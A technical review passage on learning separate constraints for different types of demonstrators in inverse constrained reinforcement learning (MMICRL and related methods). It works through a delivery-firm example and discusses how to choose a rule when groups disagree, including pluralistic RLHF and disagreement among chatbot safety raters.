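Single state-action pairs are also poor evidence of type when different types often take the same actions in the same states. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) show in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* that this overlap harms the policy as well as the sorting of demonstrations by type. Suppose n types all take the same action in the same state, and the policy copies it perfectly. Q can then give each type a probability of only 1/n, so the reward for this correct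 action falls by λ log n, where λ is the weight of the bonus. With three types and λ equal to 1, the loss is 1.10.

Their own method, EM-GAIL, gives each type a separate discriminator and does not have this problem. On a simulated arm that had to reach for one of several balls, the two methods were about equally accurate with two types (98.3% for InfoGAIL and 99.2% for EM-GAIL). With four types, InfoGAIL's accuracy fell to 52.4%, while EM-GAIL's was 96.8%.

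### The MMICRL loop

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, applied this approach to constraints. Their method, MMICRL, gives all types the same reward and learns a separate permissibility φ(s, a | z) and a separate policy for each type z. Someone has to set the number of types in advance. The policies should vary widely as a group, but each should behave consistently once the type is known, an aim that *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already pursued for robot skills. In symbols, MMICRL minimises

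−α₁ H(trajectory) + α₂ H(trajectory | type),

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between trajectory and type, so this objective is closely related to InfoGAIL's. When Qiao and colleagues removed the second term, the program produced trajectories of only one type.

Each round of training has four steps. First, the program runs every policy in the driving simulator. It records which policy produced each trajectory and uses these labels to fit a density p(s, a | z), an estimate of how often type z visits each state and action. The density model is a neural network that predicts the numbers describing a state and action one at a time. Each prediction is a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the type and on the numbers before it.

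Second, the program uses this density to sort the recordings. It assigns each recorded trajectory as a whole to the type with the largest value of

Σ log p(s, a | z),

summed over all the steps. Qiao and colleagues sort whole trajectories because different types can behave alike for part of a journey. A stretch of road that both types use equally often adds the same amount to both sums and so has no effect on the result.

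Third, the program updates each type's permissibility with the rule from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using only the recordings assigned to that type and the trajectories of that type's policy.

Fourth, each policy learns to maximise reward within its own constraint, with a bonus for behaving recognisably like its own type. The program then repeats these steps with the new policies until they reproduce the recordings.

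The density model learns only from the policies' own driving, not from the recordings it sorts, so the first sorting depends on how the untrained policies happen to differ. If one policy takes the ring road slightly more often, the lorries' recordings go to that policy, and the next update makes it avoid the school street even more. But if the two policies initially differ mainly in speed, the first sorting separates fast drivers from slow ones. Methods that sort by goal have a similar difficulty. *LiMIIRL* (2021) reports that a carefully chosen starting point helped such a method avoid poor solutions and sort behaviour much better.

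The bonus in the fourth step can become a huge penalty if it is set to log p(z | trajectory), the log-probability that the trajectory belongs to the policy's own type. If each of 50 steps is three times as likely under the other type, the penalty is about 55, which could outweigh the reward for driving well. The penalty may also be wrong early in training, when the density model is still inaccurate.

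Qiao and colleagues replace it with a contrastive term, which compares each step with typical examples of every type. From each trajectory in a type's set, the program picks the step that best distinguishes the type, meaning the one where log p(s, a | z) exceeds its average under the other types by the most. For the car drivers, this would probably be a moment on the school street. These examples form a probing set for each type. A step by policy z then earns

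log [ exp(similarity to the probing set of z) / Σ exp(similarity to the probing set of each type) ].

The similarity between a step and one example is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, and the program adds up the cosines over the probing set. With two types and one example each, a step earns between −2.13 and −0.13, however confident the density model is. This keeps the bonus in proportion but brings back a weakness of InfoGAIL. On a road that both types use, a step is about equally similar to both probing sets and earns log ½, or −0.69. A policy therefore loses a little reward for every step on shared road, although the sorting correctly ignores such steps.

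### How certain a sorting is

To turn the sums into probabilities, Qiao and colleagues treat the steps as independent and all types as equally common beforehand. Suppose every step in a trajectory is 1.2 times as likely under type A as under type B. After n steps, the probability of type A is

1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1),

which is 0.55 after one step, 0.86 after 10 and over 0.999 after 50. A tiny difference in each step thus becomes near-certainty over a whole trajectory.

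This certainty is largely unjustified, because the steps of a trip are not independent. Suppose group A takes the ring road on 60% of trips and group B on 50%, and every trip has 50 steps on either road. The driver makes one decision, at the first junction, and then follows the road. Group A spends 1.2 times as large a share of its time on each stretch of the ring road as group B, so the density ratio is 1.2 at all 50 steps. The formula therefore gives a probability of over 0.999 that a trip on the ring road belongs to group A. The correct figure is 0.55, because the driver made only one choice.

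The formula used by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues does not have this problem. It multiplies the probabilities of the actions given the states, and once a van is on the ring road, both groups follow it with probability 1, so those 49 steps leave the product unchanged.

Counting one choice many times can also change the assignment. Suppose the van brakes for a crossing in its last step, which drivers in group B do five times as often as those in group A. The action probabilities now give group B a probability of 0.81. The density rule still gives group A more than 0.999, because it counts the braking once and the choice of road 50 times. But a density over states has the advantage of using the car's starting position, which the action probabilities don't take into account. This position can be evidence of the car's type if a recording starts in the middle of a journey, as motorway recordings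 usually do.

The definition of a trajectory matters even more. The firm in the earlier example has 70 lorry drivers, who never use the school street, and 30 car drivers, who use it on 88% of trips. If each trajectory is a single trip, the program can at best separate the trips by road, with one group for the ring road and one for the school street. About four of every 100 trips are by car drivers on the ring road, and these are grouped with the lorry trips. That hardly affects the lorries' constraint, but the other group now contains only trips past the school, as if the ring road were closed to cars. Forbidding the ring road raises the log-likelihood of each of these trips by 0.13, more than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for accepting a ban. MMICRL's update would also lower the permissibility of the ring road, since the policy sometimes uses it and the recorded trips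 in that group never do.

A firm whose drivers all use cars and face no restrictions could get the same result. If the program is set to find two groups, it could split the trips by road and learn two opposite bans.

These false bans disappear if each trajectory contains ten trips by the same driver. A car driver would almost never avoid the school street ten times in a row, so the car and lorry records are easy to separate. The car drivers' group then includes their occasional trips on the ring road, which show that cars are allowed there. If traffic later slows the ring road, the lorries' policy still avoids the school, whereas the pooled learner would have sent most lorries past the school.

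Dividing the demonstrations into groups leaves less data for learning each constraint, even if every demonstration is sorted correctly. With 20 recorded trips by drivers who want to save time, there was a 38% chance that none used the country road, which would make it look forbidden. If those trips are split evenly between two groups, the chance rises to 62% for each group. In MMICRL, the groups share a neural network, so some of what it learns about one group may carry over to the other, but this isn't guaranteed.

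### Results on grids and simulated robots

Qiao and colleagues compared MMICRL with four alternatives. Two fit a single constraint to the pooled demonstrations, one with the maximum-entropy permissibility method and the other with a simple classifier. The third, which they call InfoGAIL-ICRL, sorts single state-action pairs instead of trajectories. The fourth is MMICRL with log p(z | trajectory) as the bonus instead of the contrastive term. None of the demonstrations broke its own type's rule.

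The first experiments used four 7-by-7 grids, three with two types of demonstrator and one with three. All types had to reach the same goal in as few steps as possible but had to avoid different squares. MMICRL's policies always reached the goal, and no type broke its rule in more than 10% of runs. On the grid with three types, the pooled maximum-entropy method had violation rates of 100%, 0% and 100% for the three types, as expected of a policy that obeys only one of three rules. A violation rate of zero is meaningful only if the agent also completes its task. InfoGAIL-ICRL had no violations on the first grid, but it reached the goal in only a third of runs for one type and never for the other.

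The next tests used four simulated robots. One type of each robot had to keep out of the region on the far left and the other out of the region on the far right, so the demonstrations moved in opposite directions. The table gives the violation rates for the two types:

| Robot | Pooled classifier | Pooled maximum entropy | InfoGAIL-ICRL | MMICRL without contrastive term | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
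| Half-Cheetah | 100%, 67% | 100%, 50% | 25%, 93% | 33%, 34% | 0%, 0% |
| Ant | 33%, 67% | 0%, 67% | 34%, 37% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Swimmer | 62%, 100% | 79%, 100% | 73%, 100% | 71%, 34% | 55%, 28% |
| Walker | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 52%, 50% | 31%, 25% |

MMICRL had the lowest average violation rate on every robot, tying with its simpler version on Ant. It also earned the most reward before a violation, averaged over the two types of demonstrator. However, the pooled maximum-entropy method earned more for one type on Half-Cheetah (3,451 compared with 3,065).

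The pooled methods had little chance of succeeding here because no region is forbidden to both types. By the argument about intersecting bans, a pooled fit therefore has no common rule to find. A single policy that runs as far as it can in one direction must also break one type's rule. These columns confirm that the robots need separate constraints, but they provide little evidence about how well MMICRL finds them.

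InfoGAIL-ICRL is a fairer comparison because it also learns a policy for each type. Qiao and colleagues blame its poor results on sorting by single steps, but in experiments by Bighashdel and colleagues, InfoGAIL sorted 99.9% of single steps correctly on a two-type version of Half-Cheetah, even though the robot's horizontal position was hidden. The weakness of InfoGAIL-ICRL may therefore lie in how it trains its policies or constraints. Qiao and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they measured violations and reward, not the share of trajectories sorted correctly.

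The same gap makes the failures on Swimmer hard to explain. The types swim in opposite directions, so they should be easy to tell apart. But the limits on Swimmer are only 0.01 units from the origin, compared with 3 units on Half-Cheetah and Ant, so a tiny error in the learned boundary or in the robot's movement counts as a violation. Walker, with limits at 0.1, has the next-highest violation rates. Comparing MMICRL with a version given the true types would have shown how much of the error came from sorting the demonstrations.

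Each result comes from three training runs with different random seeds. Many of the rates in the table are near 33%, 67% or 100%, which suggests that a trained policy often either always broke the rule or never did. If so, the number of training runs matters more than the 100 test runs. Even if 63% of all training runs produced a policy that broke the rule, three runs would produce no such policy 5% of the time. The improvements from the contrastive term on Swimmer and Walker are also no larger than the reported standard deviations, which are around 20 percentage points.

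### Wrong labels and a motorway

Since a bad first sorting could reinforce itself, Qiao and colleagues tested whether MMICRL could recover from one. They assigned the wrong type to a random 20% of the trajectories in the first round, then let the program continue as usual. They report that it still learned the separate constraints and that the early mistakes had no significant effect on overall performance.

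This is a mild test because, if the two types are equally common, a random 20% error leaves each group with four correct trajectories for every wrong one, so the first update still pushes each policy in the right direction. If 90 trajectories came from one type and 10 from the other, the same error rate would move 18 trajectories into the smaller group and 2 out of it, leaving 8 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Systematic errors would be an even harder test. If the first sorting separated fast drivers from slow ones, each group would be consistent, and the next round might keep the same groups.

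The most realistic experiment used HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones filmed on German motorways. One type of car had to stay at least 20 metres from other cars, and the other at least 40 metres. In four settings, the policies for the first type always kept a distance of more than 20 metres, and those for the second type mostly kept more than 40. Qiao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They chose the two limits themselves, so the experiment does not show that real drivers fall into two such groups.

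One motorway rule is a stricter version of the other, which is not true of the robots' rules. A car that never comes within 40 metres of another obeys both motorway rules. In light traffic, its driver may be of either type, and no sorting method could identify which from that recording alone.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct successor of MMICRL in 2025 or 2026. MOCI, the closest recent method, learns only one shared constraint, and its experiments do not include MMICRL. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) handles several kinds of constraint and different styles of behaviour, but it aims to learn a policy that complies with the demonstrated constraints, not a separate rule for each group.

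Demonstrations do not need to be sorted by constraint when they are all known to involve the same partner. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies this case in robots that work together physically. With two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. The unconstrained robot's behaviour also helped with the inference, because it had to respond to what its partner could not do. A firm that recorded eight journeys by each named driver might likewise learn each driver's constraint directly.

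### Different policies, different reasons

Qiao and colleagues justify their sorting with the theorem that each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, which no other policy shares. Types with different policies must therefore visit states and actions with different frequencies. The theorem is correct, but it applies to types that are already separated. The learner starts with pooled frequencies, and many different combinations of groups can produce the same ones. The firm's lorry and car drivers together take the school street on 26.4% of trips, but so would two equal groups that use it on 10% and 42.8%. The learner can distinguish these cases only from repeated trips by the same drivers.

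Even a correct separation does not explain why the groups behave differently. MMICRL attributes the difference to constraints by assumption, since all its types have the same reward and the same degree of consistency. This can go wrong in a case like InfoGAIL's overtaking task, where drivers passed on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, out of habit or convenience. If both sides earn the same reward, an unconstrained driver should use each about half the time. A group that always passes on the left therefore appears to be forbidden from passing on the right, because such a ban would double the likelihood of every recording in the group.

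A difference in skill can produce a false rule in the same way. Suppose a firm has only car drivers, half of them experts and half trainees, and the school street is open to all of them. With the country road left out again, the experts take the shortcut on 88% of trips. The trainees, whose consistency β is 0.25, take it on 62%. If the program separates the groups perfectly and assumes that the trainees are as consistent as the experts, it has to explain their lower rate with a permissibility that satisfies

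φe² / (φe² + 1) = 0.62.

This gives φ = 0.22, equivalent to a penalty of 1.5 on the school street. The program has turned the trainees' mistakes into a rule against driving past the school. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that their own method would likewise respond to suboptimal demonstrations by learning alternative constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal.

The firm can check for this error by comparing the groups on the journeys it uses to estimate skill, where no rule applies. Refitting the penalty on another journey would not reveal the error. If the shortcut were worth 5 instead of 2, the trainees' fitted penalty would rise to 3.75, much as the penalty rises when some drivers face a real ban.

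Physical ability can also look like a rule. As the title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) indicates, a learned constraint can correspond to a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable. That set depends on the vehicle. At 25 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 39 metres to stop, while a lorry that brakes at 5 needs 62.5 metres. If both drivers follow the same rule, to avoid hitting a stationary queue, the lorry driver must start braking earlier. MMICRL could correctly put them in separate groups and learn a different distance for each. Those distances would suit the recorded vehicles, but a lorry with better brakes would need a different one under the same rule.

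## Testing the groups and choosing which constraint to apply

Most sorting programs return as many groups as someone asks for, with a constraint for each, even if the drivers differ only in skill, habit or brakes. So a firm should test the groups before relying on them. If the groups pass, the firm must still decide which rule a new driver should follow, because the recordings don't show that.

### Choosing the number of groups

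The usual test is to fit the groups on some trips and compute the probability of the remaining trips under that fit. In the shortcut example, 70 lorry drivers never use the school street and 30 car drivers use it on 88% of trips. If each driver makes ten new trips, the average log-likelihood of a driver's record is −5.8 with one group and −1.7 with two, so two groups predict the new trips far better.

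Adding a third group can further improve the fit to the trips used for fitting, even if the group is spurious. By chance, about eight of the 30 car drivers will take the school street on all ten trips. A program that assigns each driver outright to the best-fitting group can put these eight together and infer that they are forbidden to use the ring road, which raises the total log-likelihood by about 12. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common formula that penalises extra parameters, a gain of only about 3.5 would be enough to justify the third group, because the formula doesn't account for the program choosing which drivers go in each group. New trips can reveal the mistake. If each of the eight makes one more trip, there is a 64% chance that at least one takes the ring road, which has zero likelihood under the false ban.

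With too few groups, the program can miss a real ban. Suppose the firm also has vans carrying fuel, which are banned from the tunnel on the ring road and so always take the school street. If limited to two groups, the program would probably put the vans with the cars, which behave similarly. A single car trip through the tunnel would then stop the program from inferring the vans' ban.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a bound with the same trade-off for people who compare a language model's answers. With more groups, the error from treating different people alike shrinks, but the error from having less data per group grows. This second error falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

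Held-out likelihood can also miss a bad grouping. The researchers behind *LiMIIRL* generated 100 demonstrations with three different goals on each of 100 random grids. They compared random starting points with starting points based on the demonstrations' features:

| Start | Negative log-likelihood on new data | Grouping error (0 is perfect) | Loss from wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
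| Based on features | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups given | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The likelihoods are within each other's margins of error, but random starts gave a grouping error four times as large. The negative log-likelihood generally rose as the researchers increased the number of groups, and it did not single out three. Two other measures did, but calculating them requires knowing the true answer.

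The firm should therefore run the program from several random starts and check whether it groups the same drivers together each time. MMICRL recovered from randomly mislabelled trajectories, but those are only one kind of bad start. Groups that change from run to run are a poor basis for separate rules, though a stable grouping, such as one by speed, can also be wrong.

Bayesian nonparametric mixtures estimate the number of groups along with their members. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that, as *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) points out, puts no upper limit on the number. The program repeatedly takes out one trajectory and returns it to group k with probability proportional to

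(number of other trajectories in group k) × P(trajectory | group k),

or starts a new group with probability proportional to

α × P(trajectory | a newly drawn reward).

A larger α makes new groups more likely, so choosing α means assuming something about how many groups there are. With α = 5, the prior mean is about eight groups for 20 trajectories.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) used this value on 20 trajectories from two types of demonstrator with different goals. After 500 rounds, the program had sorted all of them correctly. In runs of 300 rounds, it found three or four groups whatever the value of α. With three types, they report that it found the right number of groups in all runs but did not always put the right members in them. Its agreement with the true groups was only 0.58 on one map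 and 0.48 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the second map, it held three groups only briefly before merging two whose members behaved alike.

*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) warns that such methods can also produce many groups with only a few demonstrations each. The researchers are concerned about computing time, but groups this small would also lead to more false bans.

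### Separating rules from skill and goals

Suppose a group takes the school street on 62% of trips when the shortcut is worth 2. Its members could be trainees with a consistency β of 0.25, drivers who dislike the street by 1.5 units of reward, or drivers with a budget that allows the street on 62% of trips. The firm can tell these apart by recording the same drivers on journeys where the street is worth more or less:

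| Explanation | Street worse by 2 | Street better by 2 | Street better by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 38% | 62% | 78% |
| Dislike of the street | 3% | 62% | 97% |
| Budget of 62% | 12% | 62% | 62% |

Drivers with a budget take the street on at most 62% of trips, however good the shortcut becomes, while drivers who merely dislike the street take it once the shortcut is good enough. The trainees stand out on journeys where the street is the worse route, because they still take it by mistake on 38% of those trips. A program that assumed they were experts could fit that figure only by giving them a bonus for using the street, which makes no sense as a constraint.

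*ILCL* (2025) applies a related test to learned constraints. The researchers moved each constraint to new, randomly generated environments, trained a policy there and recorded 1,000 trajectories. This shows whether the constraint works in other environments, but the firm needs new journeys by the original drivers to find out why they behaved as they did.

Records of who gave each demonstration can explain much of the difference between groups. If one group contains nearly all the lorries, the weight limit is a likely explanation, and if it contains the newest recruits, skill is more plausible. Shah and colleagues point out that aggressive and cautious drivers are subject to the same speed limits, so a group that reflects temperament rather than vehicle should probably not get its own rule. Identities help most where the groups' behaviour overlaps. In an example from Bighashdel and colleagues,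 a driver heads for one of three destinations, and every step before the first exit is the same for all three.

### Scoring each group separately

An average over all drivers can look good even when one group breaks the rules on most of its trips. Suppose the firm has 95 car drivers and five lorry drivers, and a pooled list of bans leaves the school street open, although lorries are banned from it. A policy that follows the list uses the street on 88% of trips. The violation rate is then 88% among lorries but only 4.4% across the whole firm.

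Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, found the same problem with comparisons of chatbot answers. They fitted one reward model to two groups of simulated users and varied the ratio between the groups. Their overall accuracy weights both groups equally. The last column weights the same results by group size:

| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Equal weights | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
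| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. But accuracy weighted by group size is slightly higher than when the groups are equal in size, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

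The violation rate also doesn't measure unnecessary bans, which affect the reward a policy earns before its first violation. If the firm knows the true rule, it can measure them directly using precision, the share of inferred bans that are real. Recall is the share of real bans that the method found. If the firm closes the school street to everyone, both equal 1 for lorries, but precision is 0 for cars because their only ban is false. MOCI's bans on harmless tiles are errors of this kind, and a policy that obeyed them would still have a violation rate of zero.

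Small groups also need enough test trips. If a lorry policy breaks no rule in ten trips, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 100 trips without a violation, the upper limit is 3%.

### Checking whether there is enough data

When data are scarce, the constraint itself is uncertain. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CA-ICRL, a method that returns a stricter constraint when it has less evidence. The user chooses a confidence level λ, and the method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

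In their explanation, a trajectory's permissibility φ is the share of people who would judge it safe. A beta distribution describes the uncertainty about that share. The method then uses the highest value φ* for which

P(φ ≥ φ*) ≥ λ.

If eight people judge a manoeuvre safe and two judge it unsafe, φ* at 90% confidence is 0.58. With 80 votes for safe and 20 for unsafe, it rises to 0.74, because more votes make the same proportion more certain. In practice, the votes come from a neural network, which compares the manoeuvre with every recorded trajectory and outputs fractional votes for and against. φ* replaces the ordinary permissibility in the likelihood. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

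Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot task except balancing a pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. The method also earned more reward than four alternatives. On a walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% with 150 demonstrations reduced both violations and reward.

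These results are consistent with the promise but test it only indirectly. The violation rate could be below 30% because the constraint was strict enough in 70% of cases and the policies obeyed it, or because the constraints were always slightly too loose but the policies seldom did what they wrongly allowed. A direct test would compare the learned constraint with the true one over many sets of demonstrations. The confidence level also depends on how realistic the network's votes are. In a check with 500 trajectories, the network's probabilities were more accurate than those of an earlier probabilistic method on four robots and about as accurate on the pendulum.

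The guarantee becomes ambiguous when the data are a mixture, because it refers to a single true constraint. Suppose the 30% of the firm's drivers who drive cars consider a trip past the school permissible. If three out of ten drivers say so, φ* at 90% confidence is 0.17, and if 300 out of 1,000 do, it is 0.28. With still more votes it approaches 0.30, although the right value is 0 for a lorry and 1 for a car. More data make the estimate of the proportion more precise but don't show which kind of vehicle comes next. The method also assumes that the demonstrators never make mistakes.

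Fitting each group separately makes the guarantee meaningful again if the groups are right, but a driver in the wrong group gets no guarantee. Separate fitting also requires more data. If three groups each have 90% confidence and their errors are independent, the chance that all three constraints are strict enough is 73%. To reach 90% overall, each group would need about 96.5% confidence, which makes its constraint stricter, and each group has only part of the data.

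### Four rules for the school street

Suppose the firm has two reliable groups. It could give each type its own rule, apply the strictest rule to everyone, apply the majority's rule to everyone, or choose the rule that is best for the worst-served group. The table shows how often each vehicle would pass the school if the shortcut is worth 2:

| Choice | 70 lorries, 30 cars: lorries | 70 lorries, 30 cars: cars | 30 lorries, 70 cars: lorries | 30 lorries, 70 cars: cars |
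|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule per type | 0% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| The strictest rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The majority's rule | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Best for the worst served | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Having a separate rule for each vehicle type makes the lorries obey the weight limit and lets the cars keep their shortcut, so it is the best choice when the firm can tell vehicles apart. It becomes risky when the firm is unsure of a vehicle's type. If a lorry passing the school does M units of harm, an unidentified vehicle should use the street only if the probability that it is a lorry is below 2/M. This threshold is 20% if M is 10, but only 0.2% if M is 1,000. Separate rules also suit a weight limit better than a rule that protects other people. If some drivers avoid the street to protect the children, a driver who doesn't share that concern puts the children at just as much risk by using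 it.

The strictest rule works without identifying anyone, but in this example it reduces the reward for each car trip by an average of 1.76 units. This loss grows with every group because the bans accumulate. Adding the fuel vans would close both the school street and the ring road to everyone. False bans accumulate too. If each of three groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly banning a particular road, that road has a 27% chance of closing to everyone.

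Majority rule is simple, and no single eccentric or mistaken driver can impose a ban. But the lorries' weight limit does not disappear when the firm buys more cars, and the majority in a dataset may just reflect which drivers the firm happened to record. Majority rule would be hard to defend for a legal or physical limit. It makes more sense for conventions, where the point is for everyone to do the same thing.

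Chakraborty and colleagues developed their method, also called MaxMin-RLHF, for the remaining choice. It first assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices. It then trains a single language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and improving the model for that group. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is the more common weighted sum of rewards with the least favourable weights.

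In the experiments, every user was in the correct group after four iterations. On one pair of groups, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 57.8% of comparisons for one group and 55.6% for the other. A model trained on a single reward from data with a 10:1 split won 56.0% of comparisons for the majority and 45.0% for the minority. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the people and judged the answers. The two groups' wishes were also compatible enough that one model could improve on the original for both, whereas no single policy can let cars use the shortcut and keep lorries off it.

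The result of a max-min rule also depends on what counts as zero. In the table, the ring road is worth 0 to both groups, so the lorries are worst off whenever anyone uses the street, and the best rule is to close it. If the firm instead measured how far each group falls short of its own best outcome, the largest shortfall would be smallest when everyone used the street on a fraction 2/M of trips. If M is 10, lorries would break the weight limit on 20% of their trips. Comparisons between answers cannot determine where zero should be, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in utility. Adding 5 to all of one group's utilities fits its comparisons equally well but may stop that group from ever counting as the worst off.

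Park and colleagues offer a range of compromises. Their formula combines the rewards rᵢ of different people into

(1/t) log(average of exp(t rᵢ)).

The combined value approaches the ordinary mean as t approaches 0, and the minimum as t goes to minus infinity. Suppose there are one lorry and 99 cars, with M equal to 10. The street is worth −8 to the lorry and 2 to each car, so the mean is 1.9 and the street would be opened under that rule. With t = −1, the combined value is −3.4, so the street stays closed.

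Rules that protect the people served worst also reward exaggeration. In an example by Park and colleagues, one person gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. Under the minimum rule, honest reports give that answer a combined probability of one third. If the first person claims 13/15 instead, the combined probability rises to 0.6, that person's true opinion, however many others there are. The researchers propose charging people for the effect their reports have on others, which removes the incentive to lie. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) likewise treats strategic reporting as a central difficulty when groups disagree.

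Recent work provides guarantees for several groups without optimising only for the worst-off one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) sets a minimum for each group and then maximises average utility among the options that meet all the minimums. For the delivery firm, the minimum could be that no lorry passes the school, and the method would then save everyone else as much time as possible. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves bounds that hold for every given group at once, even if the groups overlap. The bounds are tighter for groups whose members nearly agree, which is another reason to check the grouping first.

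### When people disagree about safety

The firm can look up the weight limit, but many judgements about chatbots have no such reference. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

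Under the strictest rule, a single objection would block a conversation. If each of the 104 raters had an independent 3% chance of marking a harmless conversation as unsafe, the rule would block about 96% of harmless conversations. Majority rule tends to block too few conversations. The crowd's majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations, including 30% that the expert labeled "unsafe" and the crowd labeled "safe".

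Learning a separate rule for each type of rater requires knowing which raters share a standard. DICES records each rater's identity, age group, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can check whether someone is consistently strict. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic categories do, but are costly to collect. Groups may also have different rules that lead to the same judgements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some rules unique to one group were only another way of describing conversations on which the groups agreed. Comparing what the rules permit is therefore safer than comparing how a program expresses them.

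Most datasets have far fewer raters, which makes it hard to tell a minority's standard from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts with three raters each and notes that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. If a third of the population considers a post unsafe, most of a random panel of three will consider it unsafe about 26% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 raters and still say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. They treated giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work, but a sincere rater with an extreme standard could also do this. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that DICES does not deliberately seek out the cases on which people are most likely to disagree.

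Keeping the disagreement in the training data can make a model safer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), it reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. That figure doesn't count the harmless answers the model stopped giving, so it favours strict rules. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers report what they restrict, who set the limit and whether it suppresses some groups more than others. A developer who adopted the expert's labels in DICES, for example, would have to explain why those labels override the crowd's on a third of the conversations.
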